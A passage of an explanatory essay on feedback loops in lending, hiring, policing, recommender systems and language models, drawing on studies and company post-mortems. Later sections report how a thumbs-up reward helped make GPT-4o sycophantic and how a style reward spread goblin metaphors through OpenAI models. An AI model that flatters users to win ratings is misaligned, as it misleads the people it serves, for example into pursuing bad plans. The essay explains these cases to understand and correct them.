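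This weighting is another form of reject inference, and it works only if the recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues could check this because applicants were assigned at random to strict or lenient recruiters. If recruiters were good at spotting qualities the data didn't record, the applicants strict recruiters chose should have done better at interview than those lenient recruiters chose, but they didn't. Lenient recruiters also let through borderline applicants whom strict ones would have rejected, so some of the missing outcomes could be observed directly. In this group, too, applicants with high model scores were more likely to get the job.

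| Who chose the interviewees | Share who would get the job | Share Black or Hispanic | Share women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters at choosing applicants the company would hire, but this doesn't show how well those applicants would do the job, and only a few hundred employees had performance ratings. The exploring model's estimated hiring rate was 5 percentage points below the standard model's, possibly because it chose some candidates whose prospects were less certain. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among its choices was nearly six times the standard model's.

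In the study, exploration corrected an error only in a simulation. The company never used the models, so each could learn only from applicants it selected whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and Li and colleagues saw no sign of learning in either model over the 16 months. In the simulation, they made Black applicants increasingly successful during 2018. The standard model selected few of them for interviews and was slow to adjust, whereas the exploring model soon had enough results to raise its estimates.

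### A sleep reminder that worked as exploration

A platform can explore without intending to. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a week-long campaign in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to bed. For a random 10 per cent of users, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The paper compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

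During the campaign, late-night use among users with the boosted reminders was 14.75 per cent higher than in the other group, and their overall use was 2.18 per cent higher. Overall use remained about 1 per cent higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight.

Luo and colleagues explain this with what they call an inaction zone. If a recommender system underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos, it shows few of them, so the user has few chances to reveal that interest. Ordinary use never produces enough evidence to change the recommendations. The underestimate persists for much the same reason as the lender's low estimate for group B. The campaign acted as forced exploration by showing celebrity videos to people who would otherwise not have received them. Their responses gave the system enough evidence to change what it recommended after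 the boost ended.

The changes in users' feeds fit this account. Games, anime and sports gained a larger share, and the categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans already tended to receive. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking did not cover, stayed the same. But Luo and colleagues inferred the mechanism from these patterns and could not fully rule out that the celebrities simply advertised the platform. The size of the effect also calls for some caution. Only about 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2 per cent of the others, which implies that late-night use nearly doubled among the people who received one because of the boost, a large effect for one short video.

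If the explanation is right, the campaign corrected the system's estimate of what people would watch but undermined its own goal of getting them to sleep. Exploration, like retraining, can't fix a wrong target.

### Objections to exploration

The lender pays for a trial immediately, while the benefits come later and may partly go to others. If the 25 borrowers repay, their records reach the credit bureau, and rival lenders can compete for similar customers without risking anything on a trial. Each lender therefore has some reason to wait for another to go first. Employers have a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that a company may gain by finding good candidates whom others overlook, but that this advantage could shrink if every company explored in the same way.

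Exploration can also harm the people it includes. If the feared 70 per cent repayment rate is right, seven or eight of the 25 borrowers will default and damage their credit records, after the lender overrode its model to approve them. The other 475 applicants will miss out on loans through a lottery. But if the lender never tests the estimate, all 500 will go without loans because of a figure that might be wrong. Smaller trial loans would limit the damage, though the lender would learn less from them. Unlike the borrowers, who applied for their loans, the video platform's users had not asked for anything that would keep them awake.

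The law restricts how an organisation can choose whom to try. American employment regulators look for employers that treat applicants differently by race or sex, and the main exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* used both. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. They also tried the standard model with a quota that matched interviews to the make-up of the applicant pool. Its hiring rate dropped to about 10 per cent, partly because the quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, however strong its candidates were. Quotas also often face legal challenges. A lottery among all refused applicants does not use race or sex, but it gives more of its places to people the model had judged correctly.

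## Retraining a model on data it helped to create

An operator that does no exploration retrains its model on whatever data the previous version produced. This can correct an error, preserve it or make it worse, depending on how strongly the model's outputs affect the next round of data.

### Two songs and a head start

A music app shows each visitor one of two songs, A or B, and counts the clicks. So far A has 6 clicks and B has 4. The app picks songs in proportion to their past clicks, so it shows the next visitor A with probability 0.6. If she clicks on A, its count rises to 7, and the app becomes slightly more likely to show A to the visitor after her. Mathematicians call this an urn model because it works like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

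If the songs are equally good, visitors are equally likely to click on either one when they see it. The next click then goes to A with probability 0.6, which would make A's share 7/11, and to B with probability 0.4, which would make A's share 6/11. A's average share after that click is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as now. This is true of every later click too, so on average A keeps the share its head start gave it.

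Early luck makes individual runs differ. A's long-run share of clicks follows a Beta(6, 4) distribution, and in about a quarter of runs B ends up with more than half the clicks. If the counts had started at 600 and 400, A would almost always end up with between 57 and 63 per cent. Either way, nobody could learn from the click counts that the songs are equally good, however many visitors come.

Now suppose B is slightly better, and visitors click on it 11 per cent of the time they see it, against 10 per cent for A. With the counts at 6 and 4, the probability that the next click goes to B is

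(0.4 × 0.11) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.11) ≈ 0.42

This is a little more than B's present share of 0.40. B has a similar small advantage whatever its share, so it eventually takes almost all the clicks. If we ignore luck, B draws level after about 700 clicks but needs more than ten trillion to reach a 90 per cent share. If visitors clicked on B 20 per cent of the time, it would reach 90 per cent after about 800 clicks. Retraining on clicks therefore corrects large misjudgements fairly quickly, but small ones are effectively permanent.

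The result is worse if the app shows only the song with the most clicks. Every visitor then sees A, and B stays at 4 clicks permanently, even if people would like it twice as much as A. The refused borrowers in the earlier example had the same problem, because no new record could contradict their low scores.

### Police patrols and a way to reweight the data

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn like this to study police patrols. Two neighbourhoods replace the songs, and recorded crimes replace the clicks. Each day an officer goes to one neighbourhood, chosen with probability proportional to its recorded crimes, and records any crime she finds.

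A music app that ends up playing only the better song may be working as intended, but sending every patrol to one neighbourhood is a failure. If an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the urn model eventually sends all patrols to the second, while a split proportional to these rates would send about 52 per cent there.

Ensign and colleagues simulated this kind of retraining with drug crime in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and estimates based on drug use put their daily rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents. Splitting patrols in proportion to those daily rates would send 56.7 per cent of them to the first area, but the simulated patrols all ended up there.

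Including crimes reported by residents reduces the problem, because these records don't depend on where the officer went. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the first area about 60 per cent of patrols, which is close to the right share. However, this assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both areas.

The proposed fix is to discard a larger share of the records from areas that get more patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to area A and 10 per cent to area B, the police discard 90 per cent of the records of crimes officers find in A and 10 per cent of those from B. When the two areas have the same crime rate, they contribute equally to the remaining records, because the share of patrols times the share of records kept is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B.

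Weighting each record by one divided by the probability of a visit has the same effect without throwing data away. The same correction made each of the lender's 25 trial loans count 20 times. For the music app, it amounts to counting clicks per showing, which would give two equally good songs the same score. The app has to log what it showed, though, and the method can't help a song that the app never shows.

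Ensign and colleagues also tried the fix on PredPol, commercial software that predicts where crime will occur from past incidents, and only had to filter its input records. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's patrol allocations fluctuated widely without the filter and didn't settle on the right split. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right split. The fix depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search harder in one area, the filtered records will still overstate crime there.

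### When predictions change the outcomes

In the urn model, the app's choices affect which data it collects, but visitors' tastes stay the same. Predictions can also change outcomes, as in the outcome loop described earlier, where a higher interest rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what retraining does in such cases.

Suppose 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's standard rate. The bank raises the rate in line with predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds *ε* points to the share who actually default. The bank retrains after each round of loans, setting its new prediction to the default rate it has just seen. If *θ*(*t*) is the prediction in round *t*, then

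*θ*(*t* + 1) = *μ* + *εθ*(*t*)

where *μ* is 10. The first model comes from loans at the standard rate, so it starts with the correct figure of 10 per cent.

| Round | Prediction if *ε* = 0.5 | Prediction if *ε* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 74.4% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 99.3% |

When *ε* is 0.5, the predictions settle at *μ*/(1 − *ε*), or 20 per cent. When it is 1.2, they rise until practically everyone defaults. Both values of *ε* are much higher than any likely effect of interest rates, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

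*ε* also determines whether a mistake shrinks or grows. If *ε* is 0.5 and a data error sets the prediction to 60 per cent, 40 points above the stable value, the next three predictions are 40, 30 and 25 per cent. The distance from the stable value halves each round. If *ε* is 1.2, the gap between any two starting predictions grows by a fifth each round.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, where all three symbols describe how quickly one thing changes with another:

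- ***ε*, sensitivity:** the most the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The size of the shift is the average distance the records would have to move to turn the old data into the new.
- ***β*, smoothness:** the most the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change by one unit. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, and training looks for the settings that make it smallest.
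- ***γ*, strong convexity:** the least the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A high value means that the data identify the best settings sharply.

Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most *ε*. This changes the slope of the loss by at most *εβ*, which moves the best settings by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the one before. For the bank, the usual loss is half the squared error, for which *β* and *γ* are both 1, so the condition is that *ε* is below 1.

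If the condition fails, retraining may or may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which it never does, and a traffic app could behave the same way. If the app predicts that a road will be clear, everyone takes it and it jams. The app retrains and predicts a jam, so everyone avoids the road and it is clear. Each new version fits the latest data perfectly but is wrong as soon as drivers use it.

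### A stable model can still be a bad one

When the bank's predictions settle at 20 per cent, they match the borrowers' actual default rate. But half of those defaults happen only because of the higher interest rate. The bank's records don't show this, and retraining produces the same model. To discover the effect of the higher rate, the bank would have to charge some borrowers the standard rate whatever their predicted risk, a form of exploration.

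Stable models can also be poor by the operator's own measure. A model is stable if no other would better fit the data it produces, but a different model might have produced data that were easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when feedback is weak and the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the data, the stable model is close to the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that with stronger feedback, the only stable model can have the highest average loss of all the available models, even when *ε* is low enough for retraining to converge to it.

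Even the model with the lowest loss might be bad for the people it describes, since the loss measures only how well it predicts them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

The theorem is hard to apply because an operator rarely knows *ε*. Perdomo and colleagues tested it on real credit records, but used a formula to calculate how applicants would respond to the model. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) say in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that many recommender systems also fall outside the theorem's conditions. Researchers have mostly relied on simulations to study these systems.

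### Simulated users of recommender systems

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a recommender system whose users have fixed tastes, whereas some other simulations let tastes change. In each round, 100 simulated users each choose one item, based on their own preferences and the item's position in their recommendations. The simulation compares four standard recommendation methods with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knows every user's true preferences.

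Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users who each chose ten items, with five in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33. Some similarity is good, because people with the same tastes should get similar items, so they compared these scores with the scores under the ideal system.

Users of recommendation systems trained only once became slightly too alike, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When retrained every round, all four standard methods made users more alike than the ideal system did. The excess similarity kept growing, but the recommendations did not become correspondingly more useful, and the users who benefited least from them generally had the most excess similarity. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data made users less alike and the recommendations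 more useful.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of retraining. The systems trained once had 50 rounds of data from before any recommendations, while the retrained ones started with only ten. Some of the difference might come from starting with less of this data.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interest in an item rises or falls slightly each time she sees it, depending on whether she clicks. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender system shows her five items out of 100. With every system except random selection, both her recommendations and her strongest interests soon narrow to five items.

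The most accurate system, which knew the user's current interests perfectly, pushed those interests to extremes faster than two systems that had to learn them by exploring. Adding a little random noise to the accurate system's choices sped up the drift, because it sometimes turned up items whose appeal grew even faster, while adding a lot of noise slowed it down. The best remedy was to keep exploring and steadily add new items, so that the user didn't see any one item too often.

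Jiang and colleagues chose a rule under which a user's interest in any item always becomes extreme if the user keeps seeing it. Even random recommendations caused this drift, though more slowly. The simulation can therefore compare how fast different systems cause the drift, but it can't show whether real people's interests behave this way. Kalimeris and colleagues also object that the model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommender systems work by using a person's response to one item to predict whether they will like similar ones.

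Their own model includes those similarities. It assumes that users come to like items a little more when the system scores them highly and a little less when it scores them poorly. Under that assumption, a user's preferences stay stable only if the user has none, and any slight preference grows. In their simulations, a system found the type of item a user was drawn to and showed it more and more, even when only 0.1 per cent of all items were of that type. Updating the system's estimates more cautiously reduced the effect.

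Newer simulations suggest that "narrowing" is too simple a description. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), each simulated shopper bought a wider range of products while total sales became concentrated on fewer of them. For example, if three shoppers each buy a different favourite and a recommender then leads them all to add the same bestseller, each buys two products instead of one, but the bestseller makes up half of all sales. Whether the simulated shoppers became more alike depended on the recommendation method.

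*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) adds periodic retraining, which many earlier simulations left out. How often people followed recommendations mainly affected the initial diversity of their choices and had less effect on how that diversity changed over time. A platform that measured diversity only once could therefore misjudge the trend.

### What researchers have measured on live platforms

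Nearly all the evidence for complete feedback loops in recommender systems comes from simulations like these, in which researchers decide how users respond. *A Simulation Framework* explains that platforms restrict experiments, that the experiments they allow are usually short, and that others can rarely repeat them. It calls the evidence on the wider effects of these loops sparse and often contradictory.

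Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, divide the loop into three links. What people engage with affects what the system shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. There is evidence for each link in at least some settings. On YouTube and TikTok, for example, automated accounts that watched one kind of video were shown more of it. When Facebook changed the emotional tone of users' feeds, the tone of their own posts changed too.

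But the measured effects tend to be small or to depend on the setting, and the studies measure different things, so their results can't simply be combined. An automated account that always clicks on extreme videos may also get more of them than a person would. Stray and colleagues knew of no study that had measured all three links on real users of a recommender system.

Kalimeris and colleagues report one of the few live experiments. They studied about 74,000 Facebook users. More than 25 per cent of the videos these users had each seen over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For half of the users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, which made the videos much less likely to appear. The other half got their usual recommendations. Over three weeks the first group saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other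 interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

This suggests the system had been showing these users more of the videos than was good even for engagement. It doesn't show that a feedback loop was responsible, because the system might have misjudged the users from the start, and the experiment didn't measure whether their tastes had changed. The sleep-reminder experiment described earlier is better evidence that a brief change in what people see can alter their recommendations for weeks, but it covered only one campaign on one platform.

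### When a model's outputs become its training data

In a recommender system, people respond to the model's output, and the model is next trained on those responses. Sometimes the output enters the training data directly. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a model that tags photographs. Some people post the tagged photographs online, and the model's makers later collect them to train the next version.

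Suppose some photographs of women in hospital clothing could show either a nurse or a doctor, and two thirds of the training examples are tagged "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely tag will tag them all "nurse". Adding its tags to the next training set then raises the share tagged "nurse". If the model instead tags a random two thirds as nurses, it makes more mistakes on individual photographs but leaves the proportion unchanged.

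Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's outputs reproduce a chosen proportion in its training data, such as the share of nurses, to within some error *δ*. This has to hold whatever the labels in the data, because the labels change as the loop runs. Suppose each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. If *δ* does not grow as the data accumulate, the model's proportion can never differ from the original one by more than

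*δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

The formula follows from what happens in the long run. Let *b* be the number of percentage points by which the model overstates the share of nurses. The examples it labelled make up *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the training data and those labelled by people have no excess, so the data as a whole overstate the share by *b* × *k*/(*m* + *k*). The next model adds at most *δ*. At worst, then,

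*b* = *δ* + *b* × *k*/(*m* + *k*)

and solving for *b* gives the limit. This is the bank's equation again, with *δ* in place of *μ* and the model's share of the labels in place of *ε*. That share stays below 1 as long as people keep supplying some labels, so the error can't grow forever. If *δ* is 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points when the model supplies half the new labels and 5 points when it supplies 80 per cent.

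In an experiment with a well-calibrated image classifier, the loop did little harm. Half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its accuracy improved over the same period because it had more data.

The results were much worse for a model that labelled people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In one set of activities, about 70 per cent of the people were women, but the first version of the model labelled 90 per cent as women. The formula gives no useful limit when the initial error is that large. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97 per cent as women when it supplied most of the new labels, and 95 per cent even when people supplied half of them.

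The way a language model chooses its words can also affect how much retraining amplifies its flaws. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on data that included its own text, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, leaving out the least likely, the average number of quotation marks per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, which is like always choosing "nurse", the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

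Calibration only stops the loop from adding to an error. If the original labels overstated the share of nurses, a perfectly calibrated model would keep overstating it by the same amount. The limit also assumes that people keep labelling photographs as they did before, without copying the model's labelling patterns.

### OpenAI's goblins

A real language model went through a similar loop between 2025 and 2026, with an error that was unusually easy to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overly familiar, so OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain the complaints. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues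 to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 came out, though, employees and users noticed even more mentions of creatures, and the company investigated again. It found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told ChatGPT to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. On those figures, Nerdy responses averaged nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

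The Nerdy instructions explained some of this, but the habit had been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. One reward signal, a score used in training to make some outputs more likely, stood out. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy style, and it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

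Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in those outputs, they increased by almost the same proportion in outputs without the instructions. Some of the model's outputs then became example answers for further training, which strengthened the habit of using these words. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

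In Taori and Hashimoto's terms, the reward made the model use creature words more often than its training examples did, and reusing its outputs put the excess into the next set of examples. OpenAI measured both the reward and the spread beyond Nerdy, so its evidence for them is strong. Its evidence for the final step is weaker because it found the words in the reused examples but did not report how much less GPT-5.5 would have used them without those examples.

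OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Retiring it removed the setting that produced most of the mentions, but did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI also addressed the cause by removing the reward and filtering examples with creature words out of its training data. Those are model-level corrections, but the account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after them.

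The fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, whether or not GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are counted. By contrast, OpenAI could undo the flattering GPT-4o update by restoring the earlier version.

Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the creatures immediately, and OpenAI added a Codex instruction to avoid mentioning them. This suppressed the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

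## When clicks and ratings reward the error

A lender that wrongly refuses someone gets no information about the mistake, whereas a social media company or chatbot maker usually gets plenty of feedback on its errors, because people click on bad posts and rate bad answers. Some of that feedback is favourable, however. If the company trains its model to attract clicks and also judges the result by clicks, a fault that attracts clicks will look like an improvement.

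### Why more feedback can make a fault look better

If a company trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings, the new version may learn to flatter people. Say the company compares it with the old version in an A/B test, which assigns users to one version or the other at random. Users give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of the old version's rated answers and 82 per cent of the new version's. With 1,000 ratings of each, the difference is only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be luck. With 100,000 of each, it is 11 standard errors, so the company can be practically certain, and correctly so, that users prefer the new version. But if the new version also encouraged more users to go ahead with a bad business plan, collecting more ratings would not reveal it.

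An A/B test like this still catches many faults. If an update makes the answers slow or garbled, ratings fall and the company withdraws it. The test misses the faults that raise ratings while making the answers worse. Training makes these faults more common than they would be by chance, because it selects for whatever raises ratings.

### Facebook's extra points for anger

In 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before, and the company feared they might eventually leave. It decided to rank posts by what it called meaningful social interactions. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* uses internal documents to describe how staff chose the weights for different interactions in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used past experiments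 to predict how much more people would post if they got more likes or comments.

In Facebook's new ranking, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, and a comment of more than a few words earned 30. Interactions between strangers earned 0.3 times as many points. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), Facebook also used the points to measure whether the ranking was a success.

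The formula treated disapproval the same as approval. A long comment counted as much as 30 likes, whether it was critical or admiring. In 2018 the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was doing best. One of its posts, on things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once publicly suggested that users could click "angry" on posts they disliked, which would have caused Facebook to show them more posts like those.

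Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace the weight of the angry reaction through documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed. Metz adds some of the findings about the wider ranking change, as do Hagey and Horwitz.

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | What staff found or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | A staff member warns that favouring controversial posts could bring more spam and abuse |
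| 2018 | 4 | In summer surveys, many users say their feeds have got worse; a November memo links negative comments to more clicks |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists confirm that posts with angry reactions are disproportionately likely to contain misinformation; managers turn down proposals to cut the weight |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Research finds that users dislike getting angry reactions to their own posts |
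| September 2020 | 0 | Facebook stops counting the reaction and raises "love" and "sad" to 2 |

While users were complaining in the 2018 surveys, the company's main measures looked good. Tests that August showed that the new ranking had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Facebook took about five months to correct one fault that did show up in those measures. In April 2018 staff found that the ranking was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed in more video instead. The angry reaction, by contrast, kept most of its extra weight for more than two years after the warning.

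The delay came partly from staff who didn't want the company to decide that one emotion was worth less than another. One pointed out that anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But managers also judged corrections by their effect on the measure that needed correcting. In April 2020 staff proposed a wider cut to a related boost, which favored posts likely to attract comments and shares as people passed them on. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal memo reporting Zuckerberg's view that Facebook wouldn't launch the change if it caused a material loss of meaningful social interactions.

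As another defence, Facebook halved the score of posts that its software classified as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred points, so halving usually pushed it far down the feed. In 2019, however, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, which was enough for the top of the feed even after halving.

About three years after the first warning, Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity on the site did not fall, despite fears that it would.

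The angry reaction was probably only a small part of the problem, though. "Love" had the same extra weight, and people used it far more, 11 billion times a week against 429 million (Reason, 2021). If each was worth five likes, "love" contributed about 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion. Angry reactions could still matter a lot to the posts that attracted them, but long comments carried six times the weight of any reaction. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement. The company's spokesman added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the ranking for those divisions, but it doesn't explain why posts that Facebook's own staff considered harmful got extra points.

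### What Twitter users said they wanted

Facebook's documents show which posts attracted angry reactions, but not whether users wanted to see them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 American Twitter users that question about tweets in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and weren't told which list each came from.

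The table gives the difference between the two lists in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological list varied. Positive numbers mean that Twitter's ranking produced more of what was measured.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, in political tweets | +0.24 |
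| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking, so it was a success by that measure. A survey about tweets in general would also have supported it, though only slightly. The fault is visible only in a separate analysis of the answers about political tweets.

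Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person from the tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the person's political opponents and tweets attacking the person's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the list had much less of it and still included opponents. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

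*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) later found a related mismatch on the same platform, now called X, between users' values and their feeds. The researchers asked 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's answers with the posts in their feeds (Stanford, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to get into the recommended feed than posts that matched them, which the researchers attribute to people engaging more with what they disagreed with. Neither study tested for lasting changes in opinion, but an experiment on X described in the next section did.

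In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants re-ranked their feeds by values they had chosen themselves, and the new order was uncorrelated with the old one. But the platform had already selected all of these posts, and a relationship that exists across all posts can disappear among the selected ones, just as funded loans can give a misleading picture of all applicants. The result therefore doesn't mean that engagement is unrelated to people's values in general.

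### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The flattering version of GPT-4o mentioned earlier is a clearer case, because OpenAI has described both the training and the tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains the model with several reward signals. The April 2025 update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A small added reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the reward from users' ratings gives the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 8. The frank answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if the company adds the two rewards, the flattering answer scores 13 to the frank answer's 12.

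OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs ratings probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI reported no test of a version trained without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is uncertain.

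OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage figures, so the company was partly checking the model with the same kind of feedback it had just used to train it. The ratings probably helped cause the flattery during training and then made it harder to detect in testing.

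Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look specifically for flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake of the episode.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company watched usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

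OpenAI doesn't specify which feedback led to its decision, but users were posting examples of the flattery online by then. A thumbs-up records only the reaction of the person being flattered, who may sincerely like the answer. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they later campaigned to keep it. When an exchange is posted, other people can see that the praise is absurd or the advice dangerous.

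OpenAI acted in four days, while Facebook took three years. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because restoring an old model is not obviously easier than changing a number in a ranking formula. One difference is that anyone could recognise the OpenAI model's flattery in a single conversation, whereas Facebook's staff had to compare large numbers of posts to show that angry reactions were a problem. Another is that, when the evidence conflicted, OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well in its A/B test, while Facebook's managers kept asking how a correction would affect engagement.

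The rollback removed the faulty version but didn't change OpenAI's tests. The company therefore promised to add tests for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and sometimes to try new versions first on volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Those changes address flattery, which OpenAI now knows to look for. The goblin habit described earlier came from a different reward, whose effect OpenAI hadn't anticipated.

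### TikTok's "Not Interested" button

If clicks and watch time are ambiguous, a platform could let people say what they don't want. TikTok has a "Not Interested" button for this, which users reach by pressing and holding on a video or opening the Share menu. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University study, used automated accounts to test the button on the topics of cooking, fitness and sports betting.

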